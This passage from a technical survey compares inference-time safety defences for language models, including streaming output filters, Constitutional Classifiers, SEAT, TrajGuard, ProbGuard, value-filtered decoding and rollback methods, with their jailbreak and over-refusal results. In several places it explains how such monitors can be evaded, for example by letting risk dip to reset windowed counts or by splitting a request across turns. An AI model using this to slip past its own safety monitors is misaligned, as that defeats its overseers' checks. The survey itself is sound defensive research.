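The same cost model chose the blocks and graded the finished responses, so harm it missed during the search was also missed in the grading. Unsteered responses were not selected this way, so the measured improvement over the base model is probably too large. The February 2025 version gives no way to tell by how much.

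Wachi and colleagues' safety-hacking experiment shows why a second judge matters, but it used a different decoder, so its figures don't apply to InferenceGuard. The cost model may also have marked some harmless refusals as unsafe because they repeat the request. Human reviewers could check for both safety hacking and wrongly marked refusals by labelling a few hundred responses from each side of the limit without knowing which method produced them.

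The February 2025 prompts also cover a narrow range. The critic was trained on prompts from the same dataset as the test prompts, so the results don't show whether it would work on other kinds of request. Responses stop at 128 tokens, perhaps a hundred words, so the tests don't cover long answers, where small scoring errors can accumulate and use up the budget. Ji and colleagues left jailbreak prompts to future work, and a safety rate from ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how often jailbreaks would succeed.

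All the InferenceGuard figures above come from the team that developed it. Ji and colleagues published the paper in 2026 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which is peer-reviewed, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments. An outside group could learn a good deal by repeating just the Alpaca-7B comparison with the retry switched on and off, and having a different judge evaluate the responses.

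## Output filters and running risk monitors

An output filter uses a separate classifier, or guard model, to assign a risk score to the response. If the score is above a set threshold, the system withholds the response or replaces it with a refusal. The filter doesn't generate alternatives to unsafe text, whereas InferenceGuard uses most of its extra computation to do so.

The simplest filter scores the finished response once. The guard model can judge the whole text, but the user has to wait until generation ends, and the system computes every token even if it then discards the response. A streaming filter scores the response as it is generated and halts generation when the score crosses the threshold. This saves the remaining computation, but the filter may halt on a quotation before the model has generated the rebuttal, the same difficulty that cost models have with partial text. It also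 can't remove text the user has already read.

Many unsafe responses are recognisable early. *PGuard* (2026) describes a streaming filter for models that handle images as well as text. It reports that 86.3 per cent of the unsafe responses the filter detected crossed the threshold within the first tenth of the text. This excludes the unsafe responses that the filter missed, which may include many that turn harmful late.

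### A deployed filter and its successor

Anthropic built a streaming filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the response as the model writes it. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

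According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version refused an extra 0.38 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent and increased compute use by 23.7 per cent.

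The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers judged prompts and responses separately, so it could miss a response that looked harmful only beside its prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and response together. Paid testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, since at the older rate they would have found only about four. But across the exchange classifier and the two versions that followed it, testers found eight in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate.

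The exchange classifier took about 50 per cent more compute to run than the original pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it. This first classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10 per cent to the exchange classifier. It uses a third as much compute, so the average compute per exchange is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of what running the exchange classifier on all traffic would take. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but does not lead to a refusal, so the first threshold can be low.

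In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already produces. The probe escalates about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, according to *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, a summary from the United Nations University. The second stage combines the probe's score, weighted at 55 per cent, with an external classifier's score, weighted at 45 per cent. Anthropic estimates the extra computation at roughly 1 per cent.

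Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. Some of these may have been real attacks, so the rate of false alarms could be lower. But the filter covers only a few kinds of weapon, and ordinary traffic rarely involves anything related to them. A filter for all kinds of harm would probably stop more harmless requests.

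### Four rules for combining token risks

A probe that scores every token needs a rule for combining those scores into one decision. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over a sliding window during training, because otherwise a single token with a misleadingly high activation could get a whole exchange flagged. Other systems use different rules, and the choice affects which responses they stop.

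Suppose a monitor gives each token a risk between 0 and 1. In a response of 15 tokens, the third has a risk of 0.9, and the others among the first six have 0.1. Tokens 7 to 12 have 0.4, and the last three have 0.9. The response therefore contains an isolated spike, then a stretch of moderate risk, then sustained high risk. Four rules might work as follows:

- A single-token threshold stops the response when any token's risk exceeds 0.5.
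- A running sum stops it when the total exceeds 2.5.
- A running average, $R_t = 0.8 R_{t-1} + 0.2 r_t$ with $R_0 = 0$, stops it when $R_t$ exceeds 0.5.
- A sliding window with a persistence requirement stops it when the mean of the last three tokens exceeds 0.5 three times in a row.

| Token | Risk | Running sum | Running average | Mean of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
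| 6 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 13 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 14 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The single-token threshold stops at token 3, on the spike. Stopping on a single spike makes the rule fragile over long responses. If 1 per cent of harmless tokens had a false spike, independently of each other, 72 per cent of harmless 128-token responses would contain at least one. The rule would also let through any amount of text scoring 0.4.

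The running sum stops at token 9 and is the only rule that responds to the moderate stretch. It never discards old risk, so the spike at token 3 still counts. If the risk there had been 0.1, the sum would have stopped two tokens later. However, even harmless text exceeds the limit at token 26 if every token has a risk of 0.1. An undiscounted violation state $z$, equal to the limit minus the sum, gives the same rule.

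The running average stops at token 14. One token can raise it by at most 0.2, so a lone spike can't trigger it. A token's weight falls by a fifth at every step, and ten tokens later only 11 per cent of it is left. If the risk stayed at 0.4 for a thousand tokens, the average would settle at 0.4 and never trigger, so slow accumulation gets through. (InferenceGuard's discount works the other way round, since it gives less weight to later costs.)

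The window stops last, at token 15, because it drops each token completely after three steps and the persistence requirement adds delay. A response whose risk dips often enough can restart the count indefinitely.

The right way to combine token scores depends on what they measure. If each score is the harm that one token adds, a sum is appropriate. If each score is a noisy estimate of whether the whole response is harmful, an average reduces the noise, while a sum counts much the same evidence again at every token.

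Smoothing does not necessarily catch more attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested a rule that required a ten-observation average to cross its threshold three times in a row. The observations were apparently successive prompts, not tokens. The rule stopped no additional attacks with either of two guard models, though a differently calibrated rule might do better, according to the paper.

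### SEAT

Tan's system, SEAT, combines a running average with a small search. It keeps four partial responses, or branches, and extends each by one token at a time. For every branch, it first takes the base model's most likely next tokens, which together hold 80 per cent of the probability. A one-billion-parameter reward model scores all these candidates in a single pass, and a sigmoid function converts each score into a safety probability $s(v)$. The risk at that step is

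$$U_t = \sum_v p(v)\,\big(1 - s(v)\big),$$

where $p(v)$ is the base model's probability for token $v$. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and safety probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the risk is $0.06 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.24$. SEAT then updates the branch's running average with the same weights as in the example above, so an average of 0.10 would rise to 0.128.

$U_t$ covers every likely next token, including those that the decoder rejects. A branch with no harmful words can therefore still have a high risk if the base model keeps giving harmful words high probability. A violation state records only the cost of text that the decoder has kept.

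To compare branches, SEAT converts the running average $R$ of each one into a safety score:

$$S = 0.8\, e^{-\gamma_{\text{abs}} R} + 0.2\, e^{-0.3 (R - \mu)/\sigma}.$$

The first term falls as the branch's own risk rises, at a rate set by $\gamma_{\text{abs}}$. The second compares the branch with the others, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the four averages. SEAT refuses the request if all four scores fall below 0.75 at the same step. Otherwise it keeps writing and returns the highest-scoring branch at the end.

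The published pseudocode always extends a branch with its safest candidate. Four branches that start from the same prompt would then stay identical, so $\sigma$ would be zero. Tan's main text instead describes sampling the tokens, which avoids the problem and is presumably what the program does.

Tan compared SEAT with eight defences on four sets of jailbreak prompts: GCG, PAIR, DeepInception and AutoDAN. Some of these defences screen or alter the prompt, while others change the model's activations or decoding. The two neutral datasets, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain harmless questions that look dangerous. The attack columns below give the average success rate across the four jailbreak sets, and the other columns give the share of harmless questions refused.

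| Method | Vicuna-7B: attacks | XSTest | OR-Bench | Llama2-7B-Chat: attacks | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 69.5% | 22% | 96% | 8% | 67% | 100% |
| SafeDecoding | 2% | 62% | 100% | 1% | 82% | 100% |
| Retokenization | 76.5% | 30% | 78% | 14.5% | 72% | 100% |
| Self-Reminder | 67.3% | 32% | 97% | 6% | 69% | 100% |
| ICD | 73% | 15% | 100% | 1% | 91% | 100% |
| SmoothLLM | 68.5% | 38% | 74% | 39% | 75% | 78% |
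| Gradient Cuff | 45.5% | 37% | 55% | 26.5% | 70% | 100% |
| SCANS | 66% | 6% | 46% | 32.5% | 18% | 60% |
| SEAT | 2% | 3% | 9% | 4.5% | 10% | 26% |

With SEAT, attack success rates on the four sets were, in order, 2, 0, 6 and 0 per cent for Vicuna and 2, 8, 6 and 2 per cent for Llama2. SafeDecoding blocked attacks at least as well on average, so SEAT's advantage is in answering harmless questions.

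That advantage is large, but the measurement is crude. Tan detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so an evasive answer without one counts as helpful. The table also has no row for the undefended models, so it is hard to tell which refusals a defence caused and which the model would have produced anyway.

The attack results are better checked. A small Llama Guard model classified responses as safe or unsafe, and SEAT's reward model derives from the same guard model, so the two may share blind spots. But a separate language model also rated SEAT's responses as almost completely safe, and another classifier, ShieldGemma, scored them as much less toxic than undefended responses.

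### How much SEAT owes to refusing

Most of SEAT's protection comes from its option to refuse. Tan tested a version of SEAT on Vicuna that could not refuse and instead followed the safest branch available. Attacks succeeded 64 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the set. Best-of-N with four samples and the same reward model did no better, with attacks succeeding 72 to 92 per cent of the time. When SEAT could refuse but had only one branch, the attack success rate was zero on all four sets. The extra branches mainly help SEAT avoid refusing harmless questions, because it refuses only when every branch looks risky.

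The evidence for the running average is less clear. Removing the relative term from the safety score raised refusals on XSTest from 3 to 41 per cent, and removing smoothing as well raised them to 93 per cent. But Tan left the refusal threshold at 0.75 throughout, and dropping the relative term makes that threshold stricter. For a branch of average risk, the second term is 1 and contributes 0.2, so the exponential in the first term can fall to about 0.69 before SEAT counts the branch as unsafe. Without the relative term, the limit is at least 0.75. Small changes to the threshold matter even in the full system, where raising it from 0.75 to 0.80 increased one of the false-positive rates from 3 to 25 per cent, and lowering it to 0.70 increased the GCG attack success rate from 2 to 16 per cent.

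A direct measurement gives stronger support for smoothing. Single-step risk averaged 0.72 for harmful prompts and 0.43 for neutral ones, but the neutral prompt had a higher risk than the harmful one at 37 per cent of steps. With the running average, this happened at 10 per cent of steps.

Tan also offers a theorem that, for the same limit on false positives, smoothing gives a tighter upper bound on attack success. Its proof sets the refusal threshold at

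$$\theta = m_0 + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(N/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $m_0$ is the mean risk of harmless prompts, $N$ is the number of steps checked, $\alpha$ is the permitted false-positive rate, and $n$ is the effective number of observations in the average. The argument works only if $\theta$ lies below the mean risk of harmful prompts. With SEAT's averaging weight, $n$ is at most 9. Given the measured means of 0.43 and 0.72, $\theta$ is low enough only if $\alpha$ is above about 68 per cent, even with a single check. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at a false-positive rate that anyone would accept, and the case for SEAT rests on its experiments.

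Those experiments include two datasets that Tan had not used before, where the default threshold gave an attack success rate of 5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 4 per cent. SEAT also adds fairly little time. On a mixture of 70 per cent ordinary, 20 per cent neutral and 10 per cent harmful prompts, it took 29.2 seconds per response, compared with 23.3 for ordinary greedy decoding. Harmful prompts took slightly less time than without SEAT, because refusing ends the response early.

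### TrajGuard

A monitor can also read the base model's activations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) base *TrajGuard* on the observation that a jailbreak prompt's activations may look harmless, but drift towards a harmful region as the model writes its response. To locate the benign and harmful regions, they recorded activations for 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions and fitted a centre and a spread to each group.

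For each new token, TrajGuard measures in eight layers how far the activations lie from the benign and malicious centres. The risk is the first distance minus the second, so it is positive when the malicious centre is closer. TrajGuard averages the risk over a window of eight tokens after discarding extreme values, averages again across layers, and feeds the result into a running average. If the running average stays above a threshold for three consecutive steps, generation pauses and a judge reads the prompt and the response so far. By default, the judge is the base model with a different prompt. The response ends if the verdict is "unsafe"; otherwise, the monitor resets and generation continues.

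The reset prevents one false alarm from causing another, but it also erases any real risk that had accumulated. If a response becomes harmful gradually and the judge passes it early, the monitor has to start accumulating evidence again.

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard against 12 kinds of attack on four open models and reported an average defence rate of 95 per cent, meaning that 5 per cent of attacks succeeded. Without TrajGuard, about 65 per cent succeeded, so it stopped roughly 92 per cent of the attacks that would have worked. The best competitor, Qwen3Guard, reduced the average success rate to 8 per cent and did slightly better than TrajGuard on one of the four models. Qwen3Guard screened only prompts in this comparison, so the results don't show how TrajGuard compares with a filter that reads responses.

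TrajGuard's claimed false-positive rate of at most 1.5 per cent counts only the refusals it adds to the model's own. Vicuna-7B alone refused 37 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions, and TrajGuard raised that by 1.5 percentage points. It added no refusals on ordinary instructions. The low rate depends mostly on the judge, because without it the monitor added 18.4 points in a separate test.

The monitor mainly reduces delay. Calling the judge every 40 tokens without the monitor produced the same number of false positives but added 750 milliseconds per response, compared with 190 for the full system. TrajGuard called the judge an average of 0.06 times per ordinary instruction and 0.47 times per XSTest question. Its average delay was 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3.

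Detection took 18 to 86 tokens on average, depending on the attack, so a service that streams its text would already have shown part of the response. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence might evade the monitor. The method also needs the model's internal activations, which commercial services don't normally expose.

### ProbGuard

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to predict harm before the response contains any. The same ten-token opening can lead to a safe or an unsafe ending, so they train a monitor to estimate the probability that the ending will be unsafe. For each opening in the training data, they sample 16 continuations from the base model and have a classifier label each finished response. The training target is the fraction labeled unsafe, so 12 unsafe responses out of 16 give a target of 0.75.

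At each step, the monitor takes the base model's 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities, so it has information about words the model nearly chose. It doesn't need the model's activations, and one monitor can serve several base models. *ProbGuard 0.6b*, the documentation for the smallest version, recommends checking the risk after every token or after a fixed number of tokens, and stopping or redirecting the response if the risk is too high.

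InferenceGuard's critic predicts a similar quantity, but most of its training prefixes have only one observed ending. Sixteen endings from the same prefix give a much better target but require more sampling during training.

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted and sampled risk. With Qwen3-8B and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, ProbGuard scored 0.014 and the best competing monitor scored 0.115. A version that saw only the chosen tokens, without the alternatives, scored 0.016, so most of the improvement seems to come from the training target. The competing monitors were not trained on that target, which makes the comparison uneven.

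After ten tokens, ProbGuard reduced the average success rate of six kinds of attack on Qwen3-8B from 53.8 to 0.8 per cent on one set of harmful prompts and from 37.8 to 0.7 per cent on another. Llama Guard 3 reduced the rates to 3.7 and 1.2 per cent. But Huang and colleagues do not report how often ProbGuard would stop responses to harmless prompts. A monitor that stopped every response would reduce the attack success rate to zero, so these figures don't show that ProbGuard is usable in practice.

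A high predicted risk also isn't always a reason to stop, since a search that samples several continuations may still find a safe one.

### When stopping is enough

Suppose a decoder has 4 units left in its safety budget and is choosing between two continuations. The first has a task reward of 8 and a safety cost of 6, and the second has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2. An output filter and a search with a violation state can track the same running total. The filter watches a single response, so if the base model writes the first continuation, the filter stops generation and has no alternative to return. The search ranks the first continuation below the second because the first exceeds the budget, so the user gets an answer.

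Stopping generation is enough when a refusal is an acceptable answer. No detailed weapons instructions are safe to give, so a search could at best find a more polite refusal. Stopping also works well when the base model rarely produces harmful text, because few users then lose a useful answer. Anthropic's filter meets both conditions and adds about 1 per cent to the computation. In the February 2025 version, InferenceGuard took about 60 times as long as Alpaca-7B alone.

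Cutting off the response is a poor solution when a good answer exists but the model's first attempt goes wrong. Someone who asks about the risks of mixing two drugs may need the information urgently, and won't get it if the response stops after one careless sentence. A program that expects a complete document can't use a partial one either.

An operator could use a filter to decide when to run a search. Anthropic lists feeding classifier signals into generation as a direction for future work. If a search takes 60 times as long as ordinary generation, running it on 0.05 per cent of responses would add 3 per cent to average generation time. Running it on the 5.5 per cent that the probe escalates would add 330 per cent, so the search should come after the second classifier. The flagged prompts would also be among the hardest to search, so the operator would still need a refusal to return when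 the search fails.

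## Other ways to steer decoding towards safe text

A violation state records how much a response has violated safety constraints so far. A decoder can instead store a forecast of how the response will end, the latest safety score, text it has deleted, or its position in a banned phrase. This choice determines which kinds of harm the decoder can catch and what anyone can prove about it.

### Predicting a safe ending

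A forecast of how the response will end can rate the first sentence of the bleach-and-ammonia answer as safer than a cost model does, if the base model usually goes on to give the warning. It would rate "Here is the plan" as less safe than a cost model does when the user has asked for help with a burglary, even though those words contain no harm yet.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, filter tokens with such a forecast. The value $V_t$ is the probability that the base model would produce a safe response if it carried on alone after token $t$. The decoder admits a token only if its value is at least a threshold $\theta$, and then rescales the probabilities of the admitted tokens:

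$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \mathbb{1}[V_t \ge \theta].$$

In this made-up example, the last column shows an older approach, which multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda V_t}$.

| Next token | Base probability | Value | Filter, $\theta = 0.5$ | Exponential weight, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| However | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
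| It | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| First | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |

The filter removes "First" and keeps the other two in their original ratio of 5 to 2. The exponential weight leaves "First" with a 10 per cent chance and makes "It" less likely relative to "However", although both are acceptable.

The prefix's value is 0.65, the average of the values in the table weighted by base probability. At least one next token must therefore have a value of 0.65 or more. With exact values, a prefix that passes the filter always has a continuation that passes too. A violation state doesn't guarantee this, since a response with 1 left in its budget may have only continuations that use 2.

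Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering never lowers the chance of a safe response, because removing the lowest values can only raise the average of the rest. They also prove that this chance stays at or above $\theta$ throughout. If the values are exact, a finished response has a value of either 0 or 1, so any threshold above zero excludes every unsafe response, and the choice of threshold only affects how early the decoder intervenes.

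Their second result limits needless interventions, in which the filter blocks a token of a response that would have ended safely. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the share of its safe responses that ever fall below the threshold is at most

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\theta = 0.3$, this is 4.8 per cent. The odds of an unsafe ending start at 1 to 9 and would have to rise 21-fold to reach 7 to 3. Among safe responses, the ratio of the odds to their starting value averages 1 at every step, and a non-negative quantity that behaves this way has at most a 1 in 21 chance of ever reaching 21.

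The bound is useful only if the base model is already fairly safe. With $p = 0.3$ and the same threshold, the bound is 100 per cent. It also requires exact values, which a trained predictor can't supply. Einbinder and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on a separate set of safe responses, so that the filter would interfere with at most a chosen share of them. In their tests, the measured rate of interference was close to the chosen share.

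The third result is that errors of up to 0.1 in the predicted values don't change the filter's output, because no token in the table has a value within 0.1 of the threshold. Under exponential weighting, the same errors could shift up to about 10 per cent of the probability. But if the token "It" had a value of 0.55, an error of this size could make the filter exclude it and shift 29 per cent. The filter is more robust to errors when few likely tokens have values near the threshold.

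In practice, the program samples several candidate tokens and takes the first one that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest predicted value, so a response can fall below the threshold. A small network predicts the values from the base model's hidden state. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses, with a standard error of about 2 points. The noise had twice the standard deviation of the predictions.

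| Prompts | Base model | Value filter | Controlled decoding | Value filter, with noise | Controlled decoding, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 87.0 |

With noise, the value filter still did better than controlled decoding, but its performance fell more on two of the three datasets, so the comparison doesn't show that the value filter is less sensitive to errors. Einbinder and colleagues also ran controlled decoding, which used exponential weights, at the weakest of the five strengths they tried elsewhere, in order to match the two methods' constraints.

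Across a range of settings, the value filter's responses were the most similar to the base model's, and it balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as other methods or better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the responses used to train the predictor and judged the results, so the gain might be smaller with a different judge.

### Limiting how fast a safety score falls

Control engineers use control barrier functions to keep vehicles away from obstacles. The function is positive in safe positions and negative in unsafe ones, and the controller limits how fast it may fall as it approaches zero. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied the idea to text. In a later version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier gives text $x$ a score $h(x)$, and the decoder admits token $v$ only if

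$$h(x \oplus v) \ge \rho\, h(x), \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1.$$

With $\rho = 0$, the decoder blocks only tokens that would make the score negative. With $\rho = 1$, it blocks every token that would lower the score. At $\rho = 0.5$, a score of 0.8 can fall to 0.4 after one token, 0.2 after two, and 0.025 after five, but it never becomes negative.

A score that close to zero leaves little room for classifier errors. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, propose a filter that keeps the response a set distance from the boundary. They prove that the filter maintains this distance if the response starts far enough away, assuming that the transformer's activations change continuously.

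A barrier filter uses only the latest score. If the score falls to 0.1 and then returns to 0.8, the fall has no further effect, whereas a violation state would still have less budget left. Repeated small harms therefore affect the filter only if they lower the classifier's score for the whole text.

Miyaoka and Inoue tested their filter on positive sentiment, not on harm. They gave Llama 3 8B the first five tokens of each of 50 Reddit posts and generated up to 30 more. They chose these posts because the model's own continuations were neutral or negative. GPT-5-mini rated the results from 0 to 1.

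| Setting | Blocked tokens per text | Positiveness | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.114 |
| $\rho = 0$ | 368 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.141 |
| $\rho = 0.4$ | 469 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 0.137 |
| $\rho = 0.8$ | 575 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.140 |
| $\rho = 1$ | 10,500 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 0.548 |

Up to $\rho = 0.8$, blocking negative scores accounted for most of the improvement, so the limit on the rate of decline added little. At $\rho = 1$, the text became much more positive but less natural, and one sample ended in a string of hashtags.

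Miyaoka and Inoue also tried checking three tokens at a time, to avoid blocking sentences that start badly and end well. With two candidates per choice, none of the resulting texts was neutral or negative, compared with 30 per cent for blockwise best-of-2. However, their filter keeps sampling until two candidates pass, so we would expect a rate of zero if the same classifier counted the failures.

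Other barrier methods act on the model's activations. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses learned safety classifiers to define a safe region of hidden states and corrects states heading out of it. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a theorem about a controller that can change one token placed before the text. Under the theorem's mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier works as a barrier function for almost every choice of model weights. This proves that a suitable correction exists, but not that the classifier recognises toxic text correctly.

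A dialogue system could score the whole conversation and carry the score into the next turn. If one reply lowers the score to 0.2, with $\rho = 0.5$ the next token can lower it by at most 0.1. If a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, the allowed drop would shrink from turn to turn, though a change of subject could raise the score again. A violation state carried across turns wouldn't recover when the subject changes, but small scoring errors could use up its budget in a long, harmless conversation.

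### Mixing in a safer model's probabilities

SafeDecoding (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) steers decoding with a second language model that has had extra safety training. At each step, it raises the probability of next tokens that are more likely under the second model than under the original. It considers only tokens that both models rank highly, so the models must share a vocabulary.

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, remove that requirement. Their method is meant for specialist models, such as medical or financial ones, that comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. A small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, serves as the safety anchor. At each step, the decoder converts the anchor's 50 most likely tokens to text and looks for the same text in the specialist's vocabulary. A matching token $v$ gets the weight

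$$f(v) = \alpha\, p_{\text{anchor}}(v) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{specialist}}(v),$$

and the decoder rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose the anchor gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.1, while the specialist gives them 0.02 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, "Sorry" gets a weight of 0.31 and "Sure" gets 0.30, so the refusal narrowly wins. When a match would need several specialist tokens, which happens for about 12 per cent of anchor tokens across model families, the default version drops it.

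The specialist can choose only from the anchor's top 50 tokens, even at $\alpha = 0$, so the anchor has more influence than $\alpha$ alone suggests. This may help explain why changing $\alpha$ had little effect on over-refusal, which stayed at about 20 per cent on one benchmark.

By default, the decoder starts three candidates from the three tokens with the highest weights. It adds five mixed tokens to each, and then the specialist alone completes them. A judge, also Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rates each response for harm from 1 to 5. The decoder returns the safest response if its rating is 2.5 or lower, but the published pseudocode doesn't define what happens if all three ratings are higher.

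Chawla and colleagues tested five models, and the abstract of *ALIGNBEAM* for the International Conference on Machine Learning mentions seven pairs. On average across the five models, the share of responses that the benchmarks' own judges rated harmful fell from about 46 to 11 per cent on HarmBench's standard requests and from about 34 to 3 per cent on AdvBench.

For their headline figures, Chawla and colleagues instead count responses that contain stock refusal phrases. The share of such responses rose from 25.9 to 76.4 per cent on HarmBench and from 38.1 to 91.5 per cent on AdvBench. They prefer this measure because base models often produce nonsense, which the judges count as harmless. But nonsense usually is harmless, so the judges' figures better measure how much harm the method prevents.

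The first few tokens account for most of the effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, choosing among three candidates without mixing raised AdvBench refusals from 17.5 to 30.4 per cent. Mixing three tokens raised the rate to 92.7 per cent. But the anchor has no influence later in the response. When the decoder mixed only six tokens, the mathematics model opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues used 20 for that model. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests, average refusals rose only from 19.5 to 21.0 per cent.

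Forcing a fixed opening onto every response is simpler than ALIGNBEAM and did about as well on Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal rates were 82.0 per cent on HarmBench and 97.7 per cent on AdvBench, compared with 79.6 and 94.4 per cent for ALIGNBEAM. Over-refusal on OR-Bench rose from 11.0 per cent for the unsteered model to 23.7 per cent with the fixed opening and 22.3 per cent with ALIGNBEAM. ALIGNBEAM's overhead is about fivefold with three candidates. With one candidate and no judge, it is about twofold, which is close to that of the fixed opening.

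On XSTest, ALIGNBEAM raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from 5.6 to 40.0 per cent. The 450 prompts include both safe and unsafe requests, so some of those refusals may have been correct. In the one-candidate version, the mathematics model's accuracy on school-level problems fell only from 77.0 to 76.6 per cent.

Intervening at every token can damage responses that needed no intervention. Hu and colleagues tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts a multiple of an unsafe model's raw token scores from those of the model being steered. At full strength, it reduced the share of harmful responses from 12.28 to 6.55 per cent, but the quality score of responses that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to nearly zero.

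### Deleting unsafe text and trying again

Hu and colleagues designed CARE to leave text alone until a guard model finds a problem. Their main experiments used these steps:

1. The decoder generates text normally but withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user.
2. After every 20 new tokens, the guard model reads the prompt and the whole response.
3. If it classifies the response as unsafe, the decoder deletes the 40 withheld tokens and restores the base model's earlier cache.
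4. The decoder generates 40 replacement tokens with a chosen intervention and checks again, up to five times.

Hu and colleagues propose self-criticism as the intervention. The decoder gives the model its unsafe response and asks for a short reflection that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The reflection becomes the replacement text, so the user sees the response change course partway through.

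They tested several interventions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails. Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the response over its own. Waiting time is the initial 40-token delay plus 40 tokens for each replacement.

| Replacement method | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
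| Contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Deleting text and sampling again from the same model did little to reduce harmful responses, which made up 12.28 per cent of the total without any intervention. With self-criticism, the next attempt draws on information about the deleted text. InferenceGuard's retry does something similar by suppressing the tokens of failed blocks.

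CARE also avoided most of the damage that contrastive decoding did when it acted on every token, and left fewer harmful responses.

Withholding more text reduced harmful responses more than allowing more attempts did. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts did not lower the rate of harmful responses below about 4.5 per cent. Enlarging the buffer reduced the rate to about 1 per cent, with an average wait of 120 tokens. A larger buffer is probably more likely to contain the whole harmful passage.

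A variant that uses less compute rolls back once, then steers the rest of the response without further checks. With contrastive decoding at full strength, it reduced the average wait to about 40 tokens and harmful responses to 3.54 per cent, but quality fell to 45.41.

CARE's guard model outputs only a yes-or-no label, so a passage just below its threshold adds nothing to a running total of risk. *RBCBF* uses rollback too, but chooses where to resume based on the risk accumulated along the prefix, then adjusts the next-token distribution under several rules. Its abstract reports fewer harmful responses and fewer recurring violations than earlier rollback methods.

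### Exact memory for banned phrases

Some rules don't need a trained judge. Suppose an operator bans the phrase "very very stupid", and each word is one token. The decoder has to track how much of the phrase the latest words match. A finite automaton does this with a fixed set of states and a table of transitions:

| Current state | Next token is "very" | Next token is "stupid" | Any other token |
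|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: "very" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: "very very" | 2 | Blocked | 0 |

After "That was very very very", the automaton is in state 2, because the last two words match the start of the banned phrase. The decoder sets the probability of "stupid" to zero and rescales the rest. If "stupid" had a probability of 0.4 and "silly" 0.3, "silly" would now have 0.5. A program that returned to state 0 at the third "very" would let the phrase through.

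Each additional three-token ban adds at most two states to a combined automaton, because the decoder only has to track the longest partial match. Ten such bans therefore need at most 21 states.

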